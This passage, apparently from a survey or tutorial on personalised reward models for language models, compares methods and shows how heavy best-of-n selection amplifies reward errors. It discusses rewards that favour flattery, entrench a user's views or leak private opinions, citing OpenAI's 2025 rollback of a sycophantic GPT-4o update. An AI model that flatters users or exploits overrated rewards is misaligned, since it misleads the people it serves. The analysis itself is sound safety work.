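| Method | Reward accuracy | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
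| No reward, no examples | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, fitted in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Although the pooled reward and LoRe differ by 19 points in accuracy, they produced equally good titles. Across all the methods, the correlation between reward accuracy and overlap was slightly negative at every model size. The simplest approach did best. It used no reward model and instead put into the prompt the person's eight earlier comparisons that were most similar to the new abstract. This advantage appeared only with larger language models; with half a billion parameters, past examples gave slightly less overlap than no examples.

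In the tests by Barreto and colleagues and by Thonet and colleagues, language models had to predict simulated users' choices, and in-context examples failed almost completely. Here the models could imitate titles that the person had written for the same kind of text, which is much closer to what language models do well.

Rezk and colleagues also show how earlier studies could have missed the problem. When they used the pooled reward model for evaluation, it scored the text it had guided above unguided text 99.9% of the time, while the overlap with real titles rose by half a point. If the same reward model guides the text and scores it, the evaluation will miss the model's errors because the scores contain them too.

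The study has weaknesses. In each Pref-LaMP comparison, the rejected title belonged to a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could often find the right title by checking which one matched the abstract, without learning anything about the author's taste. This may be why the pooled reward did so well. Two of the poor results in the table varied between random seeds, by 8 points for the alternating version of LoRe and 14 for VPL. The researchers also had to modify PReF so that it could score a single unfinished answer. They tested only token-by-token guidance, which depends on judging unfinished text, so the results don't show that best-of-n selection would fail in the same way.

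Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested both best-of-n selection and full reinforcement learning. They ranked six general reward models by their accuracy at telling answers that meet a user's personal criteria from equally fluent ones that don't, and then by the quality of the answers the models led to. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 when the models chose the best of 16 answers and 0.37 after reinforcement learning. Ma, Gao and colleagues present this as evidence that their benchmark is a good predictor, and two other benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

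There is no good evidence yet that a more accurate personal reward reliably produces better personal behaviour. Accuracy still matters, since a reward that ranks answers no better than chance can't help anyone. But a developer choosing between two reward models has to compare the behaviour they produce.

### How strong selection magnifies errors

Suppose the estimated reward of each candidate is its true reward plus an independent error, and both vary normally with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest estimate rewards good answers and lucky errors equally:

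| Candidates | Estimated gain over an average answer | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Half of the apparent gain is error at every n, so the error doubles when the gain doubles. Selecting from more answers still helps in this case, because very large errors are as rare as very good answers.

Choosing from more candidates can do harm when the reward has large errors on a few answers. Suppose the reward overrates one answer in a hundred so much that the system always picks such an answer when it is available. The chance that the candidates include at least one is 4% with 4 candidates, 33% with 40 and 98% with 400. If these answers are bad, the system's output gets worse as the number of candidates grows. Reinforcement learning can search even further, which is why Stiennon and colleagues penalised drift from the original policy.

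A developer can find errors in the features by looking at many users' results, because those errors affect everyone who gives the features much weight, but errors in Ana's weights affect only Ana. One safeguard is to use the uncertainty that adaptation already calculates. In the example with four candidates, the estimated gain from switching from τ3 to the candidate that keeps no distance from people is 0.24, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the matrix H, is about 0.95. A cautious system would stay with τ3 or ask Ana another question.

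### What the weights may reward

The aim so far has been to give people what their choices favour, but this sometimes includes things that a developer, or the person on reflection, would not want.

Flattery is the simplest case. If Ana tends to choose answers that agree with her, and the feature map can detect agreement, logistic regression gives it a positive weight. The method treats this preference the same way as a liking for short sentences. Pooled rewards have the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Many people noticed because the change affected everyone. With personal weights, only the users who rewarded flattery would get it, and they are the least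 likely to complain.

A personal reward can also entrench someone's views. Suppose Ben slightly prefers answers that lean towards his side of a political question. Once the system has learned this, every answer it offers him may lean that way. His later comparisons are between answers with the same slant, so the difference in that feature is zero and the comparisons can't correct its weight, even if he would now welcome another view. Occasionally offering him an answer with a different slant would prevent this. Someone who wants instructions for harming others can also train the weights to favour answers that provide them.

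The weights are also private information. Anyone who has Ben's weight vector and the feature map can compute σ(w_h · Δφ), the predicted probability that he prefers one answer to another, for a pair of answers about religion or immigration that he never saw. A few harmless-looking comparisons could expose an opinion he never stated, if the features link those comparisons to that opinion.

### Fixed weights, caps and outside limits

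Like the fixed penalty for touching a person, a feature for factual accuracy can have the same weight for everyone. Let g(τ) be that feature and W its weight. The system then prefers answer a to answer b when

w_h · (φ(a) − φ(b)) > W · (g(b) − g(a))

The left side is what the person gains from a, and the right side is the fixed penalty for its lower accuracy. Suppose a is flattering, with an agreement score 3 points higher than b's and an accuracy score 1 point lower, and W is 5. If Ana's weight on agreement is 1, she gains 3 and the penalty is 5, so she gets b, the more accurate answer. If her weight is above 1.67, she gets the flattering answer. Fitted weights also grow with the consistency of a person's choices, so Ana's weight could rise above 1.67 without her liking flattery any more than before.

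A cap on the personal part closes this gap. If there are eight features, each weight lies between −1 and 1, and no feature differs by more than 2 between answers, the left side can't exceed 16. A fixed weight of 20 on accuracy then outweighs the personal part whenever accuracy falls by a full point. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea for another purpose, restricting each weight that a language model proposes to between 0 and 5. With bounded features, this keeps the added reward at about 5% of the original. But in personalisation, a cap also weakens strong preferences that harm nobody.

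If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe, the left side is a weighted average of the differences in the individual features. An average can't exceed its largest value, so if no single feature can outweigh the safety term, no person's mixture can either. A developer could then check d features instead of every possible user. This applies to selecting answers by reward, but a merged model may behave differently from all the models it was made from, so it needs its own tests. *Toward Deployable Personalization in Robotics* argues for a limited number of shared policies partly because fully individual ones are hard to validate.

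A strict filter is easy to add to best-of-n selection, because the system can discard unsafe candidates before it applies w_h. Filters and fixed weights both depend on measuring safety and accuracy correctly, because strong selection will favour answers whose safety or accuracy is overrated.

Someone must still choose W and decide what the filter removes. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed an answer in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). Governments and international bodies would set restrictions that nobody may change, companies would add their own rules, and users would adapt the system to their tastes within those limits. For the reward, this means that the law would determine the filter, the company W, and the user w_h. This works best where people agree on what counts as harm. On a contested question, a fixed weight on "accuracy" may impose the company's opinion on everyone,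 which is the problem that personal rewards were meant to solve.

Another proposal is to let people see and change their own weights. This is realistic when the features have names, such as the ones Thonet and colleagues describe in words. If Ana saw a weight of 2 on "agrees with the user", she could set it to zero. With learned features, agreement may be spread over several weights, and zeroing one could have unrelated effects. The system could instead take pairs of answers that differ only in how much they agree with her, and require her weights to give both answers in each pair the same reward. That condition means the same thing however the developer describes the features. But Ana could also raise the weight on agreement, so editing protects her only from flattery she didn't know she was rewarding.
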